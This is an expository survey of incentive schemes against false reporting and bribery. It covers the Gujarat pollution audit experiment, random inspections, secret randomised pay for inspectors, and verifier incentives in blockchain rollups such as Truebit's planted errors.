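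Duflo and colleagues had independent engineers measure the same pollutants at the same points as the auditors. The results differed most clearly for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, which may not exceed 150 mg per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within this limit, with 73% of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

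Readings can cluster just below a limit without fraud, if plants clean up only as much as the law requires or if officials set the limit at a level that most plants can just meet. In either case the engineers' readings would also have clustered there, and they did not. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a safe number even for clean plants, apparently to avoid the cost of measuring.

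Across eight air and water pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limits. The auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

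Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges held a different class of audit licence, so they never competed for these plants' business.

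In the first year, auditors knew about the back-checks but faced no stated penalty for failing one. In the second year, their pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check, divided it by the pollutant's standard deviation, and averaged the results into a single score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

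Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the plants.

### More honest reports

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
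| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still made up some numbers, since they reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

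The result does not seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as compliant at plants under the new rules than at their other plants. This comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more careful simply because they had more money or knew that researchers were studying them, since either would have affected all of a firm's work. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings directly with the back-checks, the improvement was of similar size but not statistically significant, because there were far fewer readings to compare.

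About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to submit one. The share was similar in both groups, and statistical corrections for the missing reports made little difference to the results on false compliance.

### Which plants cut their pollution

Average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The fall in air pollution was small and could be due to chance. A common measure of water pollution is the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down the waste. Among plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, this averaged 191 mg per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 mg per litre, or twice the limit.

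The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because most of the plants that cut their pollution had been so dirty that they still exceeded the limits. Duflo and colleagues estimate almost no effect across the cleaner three-quarters of the pollution range, but they estimate that pollution fell by more than half a standard deviation near the top.

This makes the average sensitive to a few extreme readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because the plants with these readings had long records of violations and were also far above average on other pollutants.

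The board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When the board acted against a plant less than 50% above a limit, it used its harshest measures, a closure warning or an electricity cutoff, less than 10% of the time. When it acted against a plant at more than ten times the limit, it used them over 70% of the time. In the notation of the truck example, an honest report exposed the dirtiest plants to a large F and plants slightly above the limit to a small one.

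Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the gross cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The cost estimate is probably too low because it leaves out what plants spent on running their pollution equipment.

### The reform and the corruption cost

In the port example, the corruption cost was b0 + qd(F + W), where b0 is the price of a false report when nobody checks it and W is what the seller loses if exposed. Each measure in the Gujarat reform changed a different part of this sum.

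| Part of the reform | What it changed | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss an honest one | Raised b0 |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The plant could no longer pay for a false report through the audit fee | Raised b0 |
| Higher fee | An auditor excluded from the scheme lost better-paid work | Raised W |
| Back-checks of 20% of readings | Someone might expose a false reading | Raised q from almost zero |
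| Pay for accuracy | Inaccurate auditors earned up to 17,500 rupees less per audit | Raised W |

Under the old system, b0 was in effect negative. A plant saved money by getting a false report, because it paid the auditor for paperwork and not for measurements. After the reform, the plant paid no fee, so any payment for a false report was an extra expense it had to hide.

The back-checks put the auditor at risk but had little direct effect on the plant, because the summaries the board received after the first year were not detailed enough for it to penalise individual plants. F therefore largely dropped out of the corruption cost, which was closer to b0 + qdW. The plant's penalty mattered later, when an honest auditor reported high readings.

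Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depended on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment, and back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

The accuracy bonus looks too small to have made auditors honest by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an honest audit cost an extra 26,000 rupees per plant. On these average figures, an honest auditor in the top group kept 26,500 of the 52,500-rupee fee, while one who invented every reading and ended up in the bottom group kept all 35,000. Auditors must have feared losing more than the bonus, perhaps through exclusion from the scheme or the loss of their licence. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, so at 45,000 rupees each it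 could lose up to 675,000 rupees in annual fees.

### Which parts mattered

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. They had too few plants to test the parts separately.

The accuracy pay began a year after the other new rules. Under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the accuracy pay began, and then fell again. Reports under the old rules stayed roughly flat. True pollution is unlikely to have jumped just then, so auditors probably became more honest when their pay depended on accuracy.

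When the bonus changed at the start of the second year, the researchers also showed auditors their first-year scores and randomly reassigned auditors to plants. If some auditors had grown friendly with their plants during the first year, the reassignment would have separated them.

The evidence about the back-checks themselves is weaker. When the engineers began checking plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at those plants, but not at plants under the new rules, where they already expected checks. Like the Brazilian mayors who stole less after an audit, these auditors may have raised their estimate of the risk of being checked.

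A pollution back-check is in one respect easier to run than the planted tests that Rahman proposed for monitors. Pollution varies on its own, so an auditor cannot guess the right reading and has to measure it. The same variation makes a single back-check weak evidence, because an honest reading taken ten days earlier may differ a lot from the back-check reading. Averaging over many readings reduces this problem, but the averaging formula also lets an auditor offset an understatement of one pollutant by overstating another.

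### Extra inspections at random

The board also sends its own inspectors to plants, and the same team tested whether more of these visits would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study. Half of the 960 received about twice as many inspections as before, and the researchers randomly chose which plants in this half got the extra visits. The officials who decided on penalties did not know whether a report came from a plant in the experimental group.

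The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that the extra inspections mainly moved plants from just above the limit to just below it. In the group with extra visits, inspectors found many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times.

The reason is that the board was already visiting the worst polluters. When it chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. A random extra visit usually went to an ordinary plant, which had little to fear because the board reserved serious penalties for extreme violations. Microeconomic Insights makes the strong claim that an average plant would escape punishment even if the board inspected it every day. In the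 notation of the truck example, dF is less than g for such a plant.

The board was lenient towards most violators but could be very hard on a few. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes one plant that the board inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but the board inspected it twice more and ordered it to close again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board withdrew the order in June. Most cases ended much sooner. At any given stage, the board left a plant alone about 83% of the time, and roughly 70% of the time after a reading of more than five times the limit.

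The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the emission limits, but the letter had no significant effect. The Danish letters that changed people's tax returns had included a specific chance of an audit, whereas this letter contained no new information about the plants' risk.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection reduces pollution three times as much when the board chooses the plant as when the plant is chosen at random. The estimate comes from a model that assumes the board chooses plants to reduce pollution as much as possible. An official who is free to choose could also take a bribe to stay away from a plant, as the port officer could. But the board found more extreme violators on the visits it chose than on the random ones, so bribery cannot have dominated its choices.

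Random selection was better suited to checking auditors than to inspecting plants. The board had little idea which auditors were lying, most auditors had a motive to lie, and all of them could lose their licences. Only a minority of plants faced serious penalties, and the board already had a rough idea which ones.

That idea was still poor, since a couple of visits of about half an hour reveal little about a year's pollution. Honest audits would help the board decide where to send its inspectors. Microeconomic Insights also suggests sensors that send readings to the board continuously. However, the legal limits refer to measurements that inspectors take in person, so it is unclear whether the board could punish a plant based on sensor readings. Better measurements would also allow milder and more regular penalties, such as a charge on each unit of pollution, which would give a plant slightly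 above the limit a reason to clean up.

### What regulators did afterwards

The board's leaders approved a permanent version of the audit reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the study. The new scheme included random allocation of auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic experts. 3ie does not list pay for accuracy among the changes. A permanent scheme gives auditors and back-checkers more time to get to know each other. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the two might eventually collude, which a two-year experiment was too short to reveal.

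India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. The rules provide for auditor registration, a code of conduct and, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes, random assignment of auditors. A government-appointed agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of authority, which could damage the auditors' credibility. Much will probably depend on how the agency monitors auditors, because random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but an assigned auditor can still invent readings unless someone repeats some of the measurements.

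## Secret payments that make a bribe hard to agree on

An importer who wants to bribe a port officer has to know how much to offer. In the port example, the importer could work this out from the officer's wage and the chance that a second inspector would expose a false report. An employer can prevent this by randomly choosing how much each inspector stands to gain from honest reporting and telling only that inspector.

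A simpler remedy is to reward officials more than they could expect from a bribe, a policy Méndez (2009) analyses in *Combating Corruption with Bargaining Disruption*. If getting a spoiled consignment through is worth 100 to the importer, a reward of 101 for reporting it leaves no bribe that both sides would accept. But the officer could also earn 101 by condemning sound food. Ortner and Chassang point out that if the reward is large enough, the officer will report a violation whether or not there was one.

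The employer can instead pay the high wages that Becker and Stigler proposed, which an officer loses if caught filing a false report. If a false report has a 20% chance of exposure, the employer must pay a wage premium of 500 to make an officer without scruples refuse a bribe of 100. Every officer has to be paid this premium, even if nobody ever cheats.

### Why the importer has to guess

Now suppose the employer pays the premium of 500 to only one officer in five, chosen at random. The importer has already shipped the spoiled food. He gains 100 if it gets through and loses F = 500 if the officer reports it.

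The importer can offer 100, which any officer will accept, but that leaves him no profit. If he offers a token sum, four officers in five accept it, but the fifth reports the food, and a 20% chance of losing 500 cancels the gain of 100. An offer of 50 is worse than either, because it costs more than a token sum and the well-paid officer still refuses it. The importer therefore has no reason to ship spoiled food, and the average premium has fallen from 500 to 100.

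Ortner and Chassang also work out the cheapest possible distribution of payments. With these numbers, four officers in five still get nothing extra, and the others get various amounts up to 500. The amounts are chosen so that any bribe up to 100 gives the importer an average profit of zero. For example, a bribe of 50 would succeed 89% of the time, but the expected loss from the 11% risk of refusal would cancel the importer's expected gain.

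| Premium | Who gets it | Average cost per officer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | Everyone gets 500 | 500 |
| Two secret levels | One in five gets 500 | 100 |
| Cheapest secret distribution | One in five gets something between 0 and 500 | about 54 |

The saving comes from the importer's fear of refusal, so it depends on the penalty, F. With two secret levels, the employer saves 1 − g/F of the fixed premium. This is 80% here, but would be only 20% if F were 125.

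Ortner and Chassang compare the well-paid officers to undercover police. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. A contractor who knows that some inspectors are police officers must either risk arrest or offer a bribe that even an undercover officer might accept.

Paying people differently for the same work may seem unfair, so Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny instead, which does not hurt an honest officer. When the port could punish only the officer, it had to send 56% of consignments for a second inspection. It could instead recheck 56% of the consignments passed by one officer in five, without revealing which officer, and none of those passed by the other officers. If importers ship before they bargain, this would deter them while rechecking only about 11% of all consignments.

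Secret scrutiny is also harder to prove than secret pay. An officer could show the importer a payslip, but is unlikely to have a document about being watched. The officer's word alone should not help the importer much, because an officer with little to lose would claim otherwise to get a larger bribe.

### When secret pay does not help

If the importer can approach the officer before shipping, he loses nothing if the officer refuses, because he can then ship sound food. In an appendix, Ortner and Chassang find that random premiums are still the best policy in this case but no longer prevent all violations. Suppose one officer in five gets no premium and the other four get 400. The importer does best to offer a token sum, which one officer in five accepts. The average premium falls from 500 to 320, but a fifth of the importers who try to cheat succeed.

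Secret pay can also backfire if officers already differ in ways the importer cannot see, such as how much they dislike taking bribes. Suppose 20% of officers would accept a certain bribe if they all got the same premium. If a smaller premium would raise this share to 50% and a larger one would lower it to 10%, giving each premium to half of the officers would produce an average of 30%, and the importer would be better off. If the smaller premium raised the share only to 25%, the average would be 17.5% and the importer would be worse off.

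Ortner and Chassang show that random pay is best if scruples become steadily rarer as they get stronger, and that everyone should get the same premium if they become steadily more common. An employer rarely knows which is true and cannot tell from the total number of reported violations, since a fall could mean less cheating or more successful bribery.

A proposed test lets an employer who already pays officers different amounts check whether a slightly different mix of pay levels would be better. The employer compares how often officers at each pay level report violations, then calculates how many reports the new mix would produce if importers did not change their behaviour. If it would produce more reports, the new mix is an improvement. More reports at the same level of cheating mean that officers are refusing more bribes, so cheating becomes less profitable and importers will eventually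 do less of it. The test works only for small changes, and it assumes that officers do not become more corrupt because they resent the pay system.

### A laboratory test

In *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, Jing and Riyanto (2022) had 198 students in Singapore play Ortner and Chassang's game. In each round, one player could break a rule to gain 20 points and then offer a monitor a bribe not to report it. A violator who was reported lost 40 points. The monitor's wage was zero half of the time and otherwise one of three higher amounts, and only the monitor knew the wage. A monitor caught filing a false report lost the wage. The instructions described the game neutrally, as a choice between two production methods.

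The experiment had six versions. In two of them, the theory predicted that everyone would cheat and every monitor would accept a bribe. In the other four, which had a higher chance of exposure or higher wages, it predicted no cheating.

| Chance of exposing a false report | Average wage | Predicted cheating | Rounds with cheating | Rounds with an accepted bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 100% | 60% | 38% |
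| 75% | 11.5 | 0% | 48% | 23% |
| 50% | 17.25 | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| 25% | 23 | 100% | 53% | 32% |
| 37.5% | 23 | 0% | 57% | 32% |
| 25% | 34.5 | 0% | 59% | 37% |

When the chance of exposure was already 50%, raising either the chance or the wage significantly reduced bribery. Cheating fell too, but even the larger fall, from 60% to 48%, was only marginally significant. When the chance of exposure started at 25%, neither change helped. Higher wages then came with larger bribe offers and slightly more accepted bribes, though the increase in accepted bribes was not statistically significant. Jing and Riyanto call this a possible "Cobra effect", after the story of a bounty on cobras that led people to breed them.

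The results differed greatly from the predictions, partly because the stakes were small. In the versions where theory predicted that nobody would cheat, a player who cheated and offered a token bribe would have broken even on average, since half the monitors had no wage to lose. In the versions where theory predicted that everybody would cheat, the best strategy earned only 5 points. Most of the students disliked risk, which may explain why many did not cheat for so little.

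The experiment also cannot show whether secrecy saves money, because the wage was secret and random in all six versions. A comparison with a fixed, known wage of the same average would be more informative. The players could communicate only through the bribe offer, so monitors could not try to convince violators that their wages were high.

### Rewarding the violator as well

In Ortner and Chassang's model, an inspector finds evidence only against people who have cheated. Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, argue that secret wages stop working if evidence can also turn up against people who made an effort to comply. Such a person gains by offering at least a small bribe, because the inspector may have little to lose by accepting it. They propose giving the person under inspection a random reward too.

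In the paper's example, a developer would earn £10m from a new hotel. The regulator hires an auditor to find out whether the hotel would harm local wildlife. The auditor can destroy evidence of harm but cannot invent it, and the regulator refuses permission if the auditor reports any. A guaranteed reward of £10.1m for evidence would prevent bribery, but the regulator would have to pay it every time the auditor found evidence of harm.

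A coin toss that only the auditor sees can reduce the cost. If the coin lands heads, the auditor gets £5m for reporting evidence and the developer gets nothing. If it lands tails, the auditor gets nothing for reporting evidence and the developer gets £10m.

If the developer offers less than £5m, the auditor accepts only after tails, when the developer would have received £10m without paying a bribe. The auditor always accepts £5m, but paying it leaves the developer with £5m, which is what the developer would receive on average by letting the auditor report. So the developer cannot gain from a bribe. The scheme costs the regulator £7.5m on average, plus a small amount to break the tie.

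Economists call this a *lemons problem*, after George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. A buyer who cannot judge a car should worry if the seller is eager, because owners of bad cars, or "lemons", are the most eager to sell. Similarly, an auditor who accepts a small bribe has probably seen tails. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) had already used secret random payments in this way, and showed that preventing collusion need not cost the employer anything on average. But Stapenhurst and Clausen note that this earlier scheme depends on unlimited rewards and punishments.

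### The hotel and the secret hands

Stapenhurst and Clausen reduce the cost further by giving the auditor and the developer secret information, as in poker. The regulator deals each of them a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reports evidence, the regulator refuses permission and both sides show their numbers. The person with the higher number wins £10.1m, but only if it is at least twice the other number. Each side wins a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays out half of the time and the average cost is £5.05m.

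Destroying the evidence would bring the two £10m to share, but some people would refuse to split it equally. Suppose the other person would accept an equal split whatever their number. Someone holding 1, the best possible number, would win the prize whenever the other number was 0.5 or less, which is half of the time. Refusing the deal would then be worth £5.05m on average, more than the £5m share. Anyone with a number above about 0.99 would refuse for the same reason.

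Anyone still willing to deal must therefore hold 0.99 or less. But 0.99 is now the best number among those willing, and someone who holds it would win against half of them. Refusing is again worth £5.05m, so that person refuses too. People with numbers above about 0.98 refuse next, and this continues until nobody will deal. An unequal split fails for similar reasons.

It takes about 70 of these steps to eliminate the upper half of the numbers, and real people may not follow the argument that far. A larger prize of £11m would reduce this to about seven steps, but would raise the average cost to £5.5m.

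### A criminal gang enforces the bribe

The rule that half of the higher number must match the other number has a weakness if a third party can enforce a deal. Stapenhurst and Clausen imagine a mafia that pays the auditor and the developer £1m each and asks for their numbers. If one of them has a winning number, the mafia tells the auditor to report the evidence, and the winner keeps the £10.1m. If neither does, the auditor destroys the evidence and the mafia takes the £10m from the hotel.

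Neither side gains by lying to the mafia. Someone who falsely claims a winning number only causes a showdown without a prize. Both sides are £1m better off than if they had refused the deal, and the mafia makes an average profit of £3m (half of £10m, minus the £2m it pays out). The developer builds the hotel half the time, despite the evidence.

The mafia can do this because it can work out from the numbers exactly who would win. Stapenhurst and Clausen therefore replace the fixed half with a random fraction between 0 and 1, which stays secret until the showdown. Suppose one side holds 0.8 and the other 0.6. Under the old rule neither could win, since half of 0.8 is 0.4, which is less than 0.6. Under the new rule, the side with 0.8 wins if the fraction is at least 0.75. That gives it a 25% chance of winning, worth about £2.5m, which it will not give up without being paid.

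Almost everyone now has some chance of winning, so under the mafia's old offer they would exaggerate their numbers to get a showdown. The mafia would have to pay them to be honest. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that, on average, these payments would always exceed what the mafia could collect from the hotel. The result covers any form of bargaining, including haggling, auctions and arbitration. The random fraction adds nothing to the regulator's costs, because half of the time nobody wins under either rule.

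They also prove that no scheme can block all such deals for less than half of the hotel's profit, if the regulator can pay the two sides but not fine them.

### More auditors and a developer who can comply

The cost falls as more people have to agree to the bribe. A person can win only if their number exceeds every other number by a large enough margin. The minimum cost is the hotel's profit divided by the number of players, including the developer.

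| Scheme | Approximate cost when an auditor reports evidence |
|---|---|
| Certain reward for one auditor | £10.1m |
| Coin toss that only the auditor sees | £7.5m |
| Best scheme that gives only one side secret information | £6.3m |
| Secret numbers for the developer and one auditor | £5.05m |
| Secret numbers for the developer and three auditors | £2.5m |

This result assumes that the auditors all find the evidence or all miss it. Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open what the regulator should pay if only some of them report it.

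Rewarding the developer after a report creates another difficulty, because it weakens the developer's incentive to protect the wildlife. In one example, providing habitats costs £2m and reduces the auditor's chance of finding evidence from 35% to 10%. The developer will provide them only if its average prize after a report is no more than £2.1m. If the developer and the auditor were equally likely to win, that average would be about £2.5m. The regulator can solve this by dealing the numbers to favour the auditor, which raises the total cost by only about 1%, to £5.09m.

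### What would have to hold in practice

The two sides must not be able to prove their numbers to each other. If they could, they would know who was likely to win and could share the money accordingly. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest giving each side a set of fake cards, so that showing a card doesn't prove which number they have. The regulator must also make sure that both sides look at their numbers. If they agreed not to look, neither would know if they had a good number, so neither would have that reason to refuse the deal.

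The regulator must also make sure that the winner cannot refuse the prize. If two people could make a binding promise to turn it down, they would have nothing to gain from a showdown and would do better to share the hotel's profit. Paying the developer would be hard to defend in public, because the regulator would sometimes give £10.1m to a company after finding that its hotel would harm wildlife.

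Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a certain £5m to an even chance of £10.1m, so the regulator would probably need a larger prize. The prize also gives an auditor who can forge evidence a reason to do so. Stapenhurst and Clausen propose changing the numbers to the auditor's disadvantage in that case, but this works only if forgery is expensive enough.

Refusing a bribe is only slightly more profitable than accepting it, because a larger margin would cost the regulator more. If the auditor and the developer expect to meet again, a reputation for making deals could easily be worth more than that margin. Assigning auditors at random would help, as it did in Gujarat, but this is difficult in an industry with few auditors or a few large firms. The model also seems optimistic in assuming that the mafia can enforce agreements but cannot punish people for refusing them.

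Finally, whoever deals the numbers could be corrupt, and could tell the developer what the auditor holds or deal both sides numbers that make a bribe attractive. Stapenhurst and Clausen acknowledge that their scheme assumes an honest dealer instead of an honest auditor. Casinos maintain trust with certified software and regular inspections, but a regulator would need someone to carry out those inspections.

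Cryptography might remove the need for a dealer. In 1982, Goldwasser and Micali published a method for playing poker at a distance without one. It stops a player from cheating alone but does not stop two players from proving their cards to each other. Electronic voting has a similar problem, because voters who can prove how they voted can sell their votes. Designers have developed voting systems that give voters no such proof. Stapenhurst and Clausen expect the same approach to work for their game, but they have not designed such a system.

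Secret scrutiny is much easier to introduce. Von Negenborn and Pollrich observe that audits already involve much hidden randomness. A company under audit may not know whether it was chosen at random or because its figures looked suspicious, and a division manager may not know which division the auditors are examining. Shops use *mystery shoppers*, inspectors who pose as customers, so staff don't know which customer will report on them. An inspectorate could similarly hide which of its own inspectors it is watching most closely, without paying prizes to anyone.

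## Verifiers who stop checking: blockchains and AI models

A checker who takes no bribes may still stop checking. If every consignment has been sound for a year, a port officer can save effort by approving the next one unopened, and will almost certainly be right. Nobody can tell this approval from a careful one, because both produce the same report. Blockchain designers have worked on this problem since about 2015, and researchers who train one AI model to check another now face it too.

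### Results that stand unless someone objects

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. All of its computers repeat every computation, which makes results hard to falsify but leaves the whole network with no more usable computing power than a smartphone (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*).

An *optimistic rollup* gets around this limit. An operator processes a batch of transactions on its own computers and posts only the result to Ethereum, backed by a deposit. Anyone who suspects an error can redo the computation and challenge the result within a set period, usually a week. If no one does, the result becomes final. In a dispute, the two sides narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the calculation, so Ethereum does not have to repeat the whole batch. If each round halves the disputed part,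 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one, which Ethereum can carry out itself. The side that was wrong loses its deposit.

The people who redo the computations are called *validators*, and the system is safe as long as one of them is honest and paying attention. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, now let anyone be a validator. But validators typically earn nothing for checking while every result is correct, and on Arbitrum they must lock up at least 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency.

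### The verifier's dilemma

Loi Luu and co-authors named this problem the *verifier's dilemma* in 2015. If nobody cheats, checking does not pay, and if nobody checks, cheating does. Teutsch and Reitwießner see it behind an incident in July of that year, when the Bitcoin network temporarily split over which version of its ledger to follow. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem:

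**Suppose that a verifier can report only "valid" or "invalid", that an honest result always passes a check, and that a check costs c > 0. Then no system of payments has a Nash equilibrium in which the operator is always honest and the verifiers always check.**

To prove this, suppose there were such an equilibrium. Because the operator is always honest, every check ends in the report "valid". A verifier who sends that report without checking receives the same payment and saves c. The verifier therefore gains by not checking, so this was not an equilibrium.

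The argument holds however large the rewards and penalties are, because a fine for approving a false result does not deter a verifier from skipping checks if there are no false results to approve.

The road authority in the truck example solved the same problem by committing to an inspection rate. Anonymous volunteers cannot easily make such a commitment, so blockchain designers have looked for ways around the theorem's assumptions. They can accept that the operator will sometimes cheat, deliberately include some wrong results, or require verifiers to give more than a one-word answer.

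### Living with some cheating

If the operator sometimes cheats, the theorem does not apply, and the game has a mixed equilibrium. Liu and Zeng (2025) derive this equilibrium for optimistic rollups in *Games in Public Announcement*. With one validator, their formulas are the same as k/r and g/F, but in different symbols.

Suppose the operator puts down a deposit of 1,000, and a validator who exposes a false result gets half of it. The validator earns 20 whenever a result becomes final and forgoes that payment when a challenge succeeds, so a successful challenge is worth r = 500 − 20 = 480. If a check costs k = 12, the operator cheats 12/480 = 2.5% of the time.

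The operator normally earns a fee of 50, but could take 4,000 with a false result, so g is 3,950. If caught, it loses the 4,000 and the deposit, so F is 5,000. The validator therefore checks 3,950/5,000 = 79% of results. About 0.5% of batches end in a successful theft, which costs the users 21 per batch on average.

Adding validators does not make theft harder. The operator is indifferent between stealing and being honest only when the chance that nobody checks is 21%, so each validator checks less often when there are more of them. The table uses Liu and Zeng's formulas with the same numbers, plus a loss of 100 for a lazy validator if another validator exposes a false result.

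| Validators | How often each one checks | Chance that nobody checks | False results | Average loss per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 21% | 2.5% | 21 |
| Two, of whom one never checks | 79% and 0% | 21% | 2.4% | 21 |
| Two who both sometimes check | 54% | 21% | 2.9% | 24 |
| Ten who all sometimes check | 14% | 21% | 3.4% | 29 |

False results become more common as more validators share the work. Validators who find the same error have to split the reward, so checking is worthwhile for each of them only if cheating is more frequent. With two validators, users are better off if one does all the checking.

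Liu and Zeng nevertheless recommend more validators, because adding them reduces losses in the case they plot. In this example, adding validators reduces losses only if lazy validators face a heavy penalty. With a penalty of 600 instead of 100, the rate of false results falls from about 1.75% with two validators to 1.65% with ten. Lowering the cost of checking helps in every case, since the rate of cheating is proportional to that cost.

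A transport company can tolerate some fare dodging, but few people would keep their savings in a ledger that somebody successfully falsifies once in every 200 batches. The other two approaches aim to ensure that the operator never cheats and the verifiers still check.

### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a market in which people pay strangers to carry out computations. They considered three ways to pay the verifiers who check the results. A fee for each check attracts people who collect the fee without checking. A reward for each error found works only if verifiers believe there are errors to find. Their third idea was to offer this reward and deliberately add errors for verifiers to find.

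Truebit sometimes requires the person doing a computation to submit a wrong answer. For that task, the person earns money for a wrong answer and pays a penalty for a correct one. Verifiers do not know which tasks these are, and a verifier who finds the planted error wins a jackpot.

Let e be the share of tasks with a planted error, R the jackpot and c the cost of a check. If nobody ever cheats, a check still brings in eR on average, so checking pays when

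**eR > c**

Truebit's design plants an error in about one task in a thousand. If a check costs $2, the jackpot for finding the error has to be more than $2,000 for checking to be profitable. With a jackpot of $3,000, a lone verifier earns $3 per check on average, a profit of $1. If a second verifier joined and they split the jackpot, each would average only $1.50 per check, less than the check costs, so this jackpot supports just one verifier. Supporting four would take a jackpot of more than $8,000.

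The condition is the same as e > c/R, where c/R corresponds to the earlier ratio k/r. In the truck example, the authority found inspections worthwhile only if at least 10% of trucks were overloaded. Planted errors give verifiers enough violations to find without the harm that real ones cause. Checking is still not free, because the jackpots must on average cover the verifiers' costs.

Rahman's restaurant owner used the same method, secretly taking money from the till to test the employee counting it. Both schemes are vulnerable because whoever plants an error knows where it is. In Truebit, the person ordered to give the wrong answer could tell a friend and split the jackpot. If such tips were common, verifiers would check only the tasks they had heard about. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these large prizes the system's "Achilles' heel" and devote much of the design to protecting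 the prizes.

A later proposal, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), drops the jackpots. It has several people solve the same task and compares their answers, with a formal dispute if they differ. Each person has to submit an answer, so no one can do nothing. The comparison is also meant to protect against people who pool their work or share results.

### Demanding evidence of work

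Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes random tests that require validators to show part of their calculation, so that they can't simply report "valid" without checking. When an operator posts a result, it posts a short code computed from the full state of the accounts. The last step of that computation combines two other codes, which the operator does not publish. Ethereum occasionally picks a validator at random and requests those two codes. A validator who has done the calculation already has them, and one who fails to answer in time pays a penalty.

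Here the possible violation is the validator's own laziness. Lee assumes that running a validator costs $600 a month, or about $0.139 for each ten-minute period. With a penalty of $498, the chance of a test in each period has to be at least 0.139/498, or about 0.03%, which is g/F. For ten validators, that means one test every two and a half days in total, or one for each validator about every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, which does not match the other figures.)

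The test works even if a dishonest operator can block it when posting a false result. The validators do not know when a test will come, so they have already done the computation and will notice the error.

Passing the test proves only that a validator has the codes, not that the validator computed them. One person could do the work and pass the codes to others, or register under many names. Anchuri and colleagues analyse this second possibility for schemes that pay people to carry out the computation. Let c be the cost of doing the computation once and a the cost of claiming a reward under one more name. If the total reward does not fall as more names join, and each operator uses only one name, the number of independent operators in equilibrium cannot exceed

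**1 + 2a/c**

If the computation costs 10 and an extra name costs 5, the scheme can support only two operators. When names are cheap, an existing operator can increase its share of the reward by adding a name for less than a newcomer would spend on the computation, so the rollup ends up paying for extra names rather than more checks.

Anchuri and colleagues estimate that an extra name on Arbitrum costs about $0.91 an hour under one such scheme, which supports at most two independent operators. Requiring a proof based on a computation record 16 times as long would raise the limit to 29. The rollup could also support 30 at the original cost by reducing the total reward once too many names have joined.

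### Paying for reports that match

Truebit can pay a verifier for finding a planted error because the error's location is eventually revealed. Without a trusted party to keep that location secret, a system may have only the verifiers' reports to judge them by. *Peer prediction* methods pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's.

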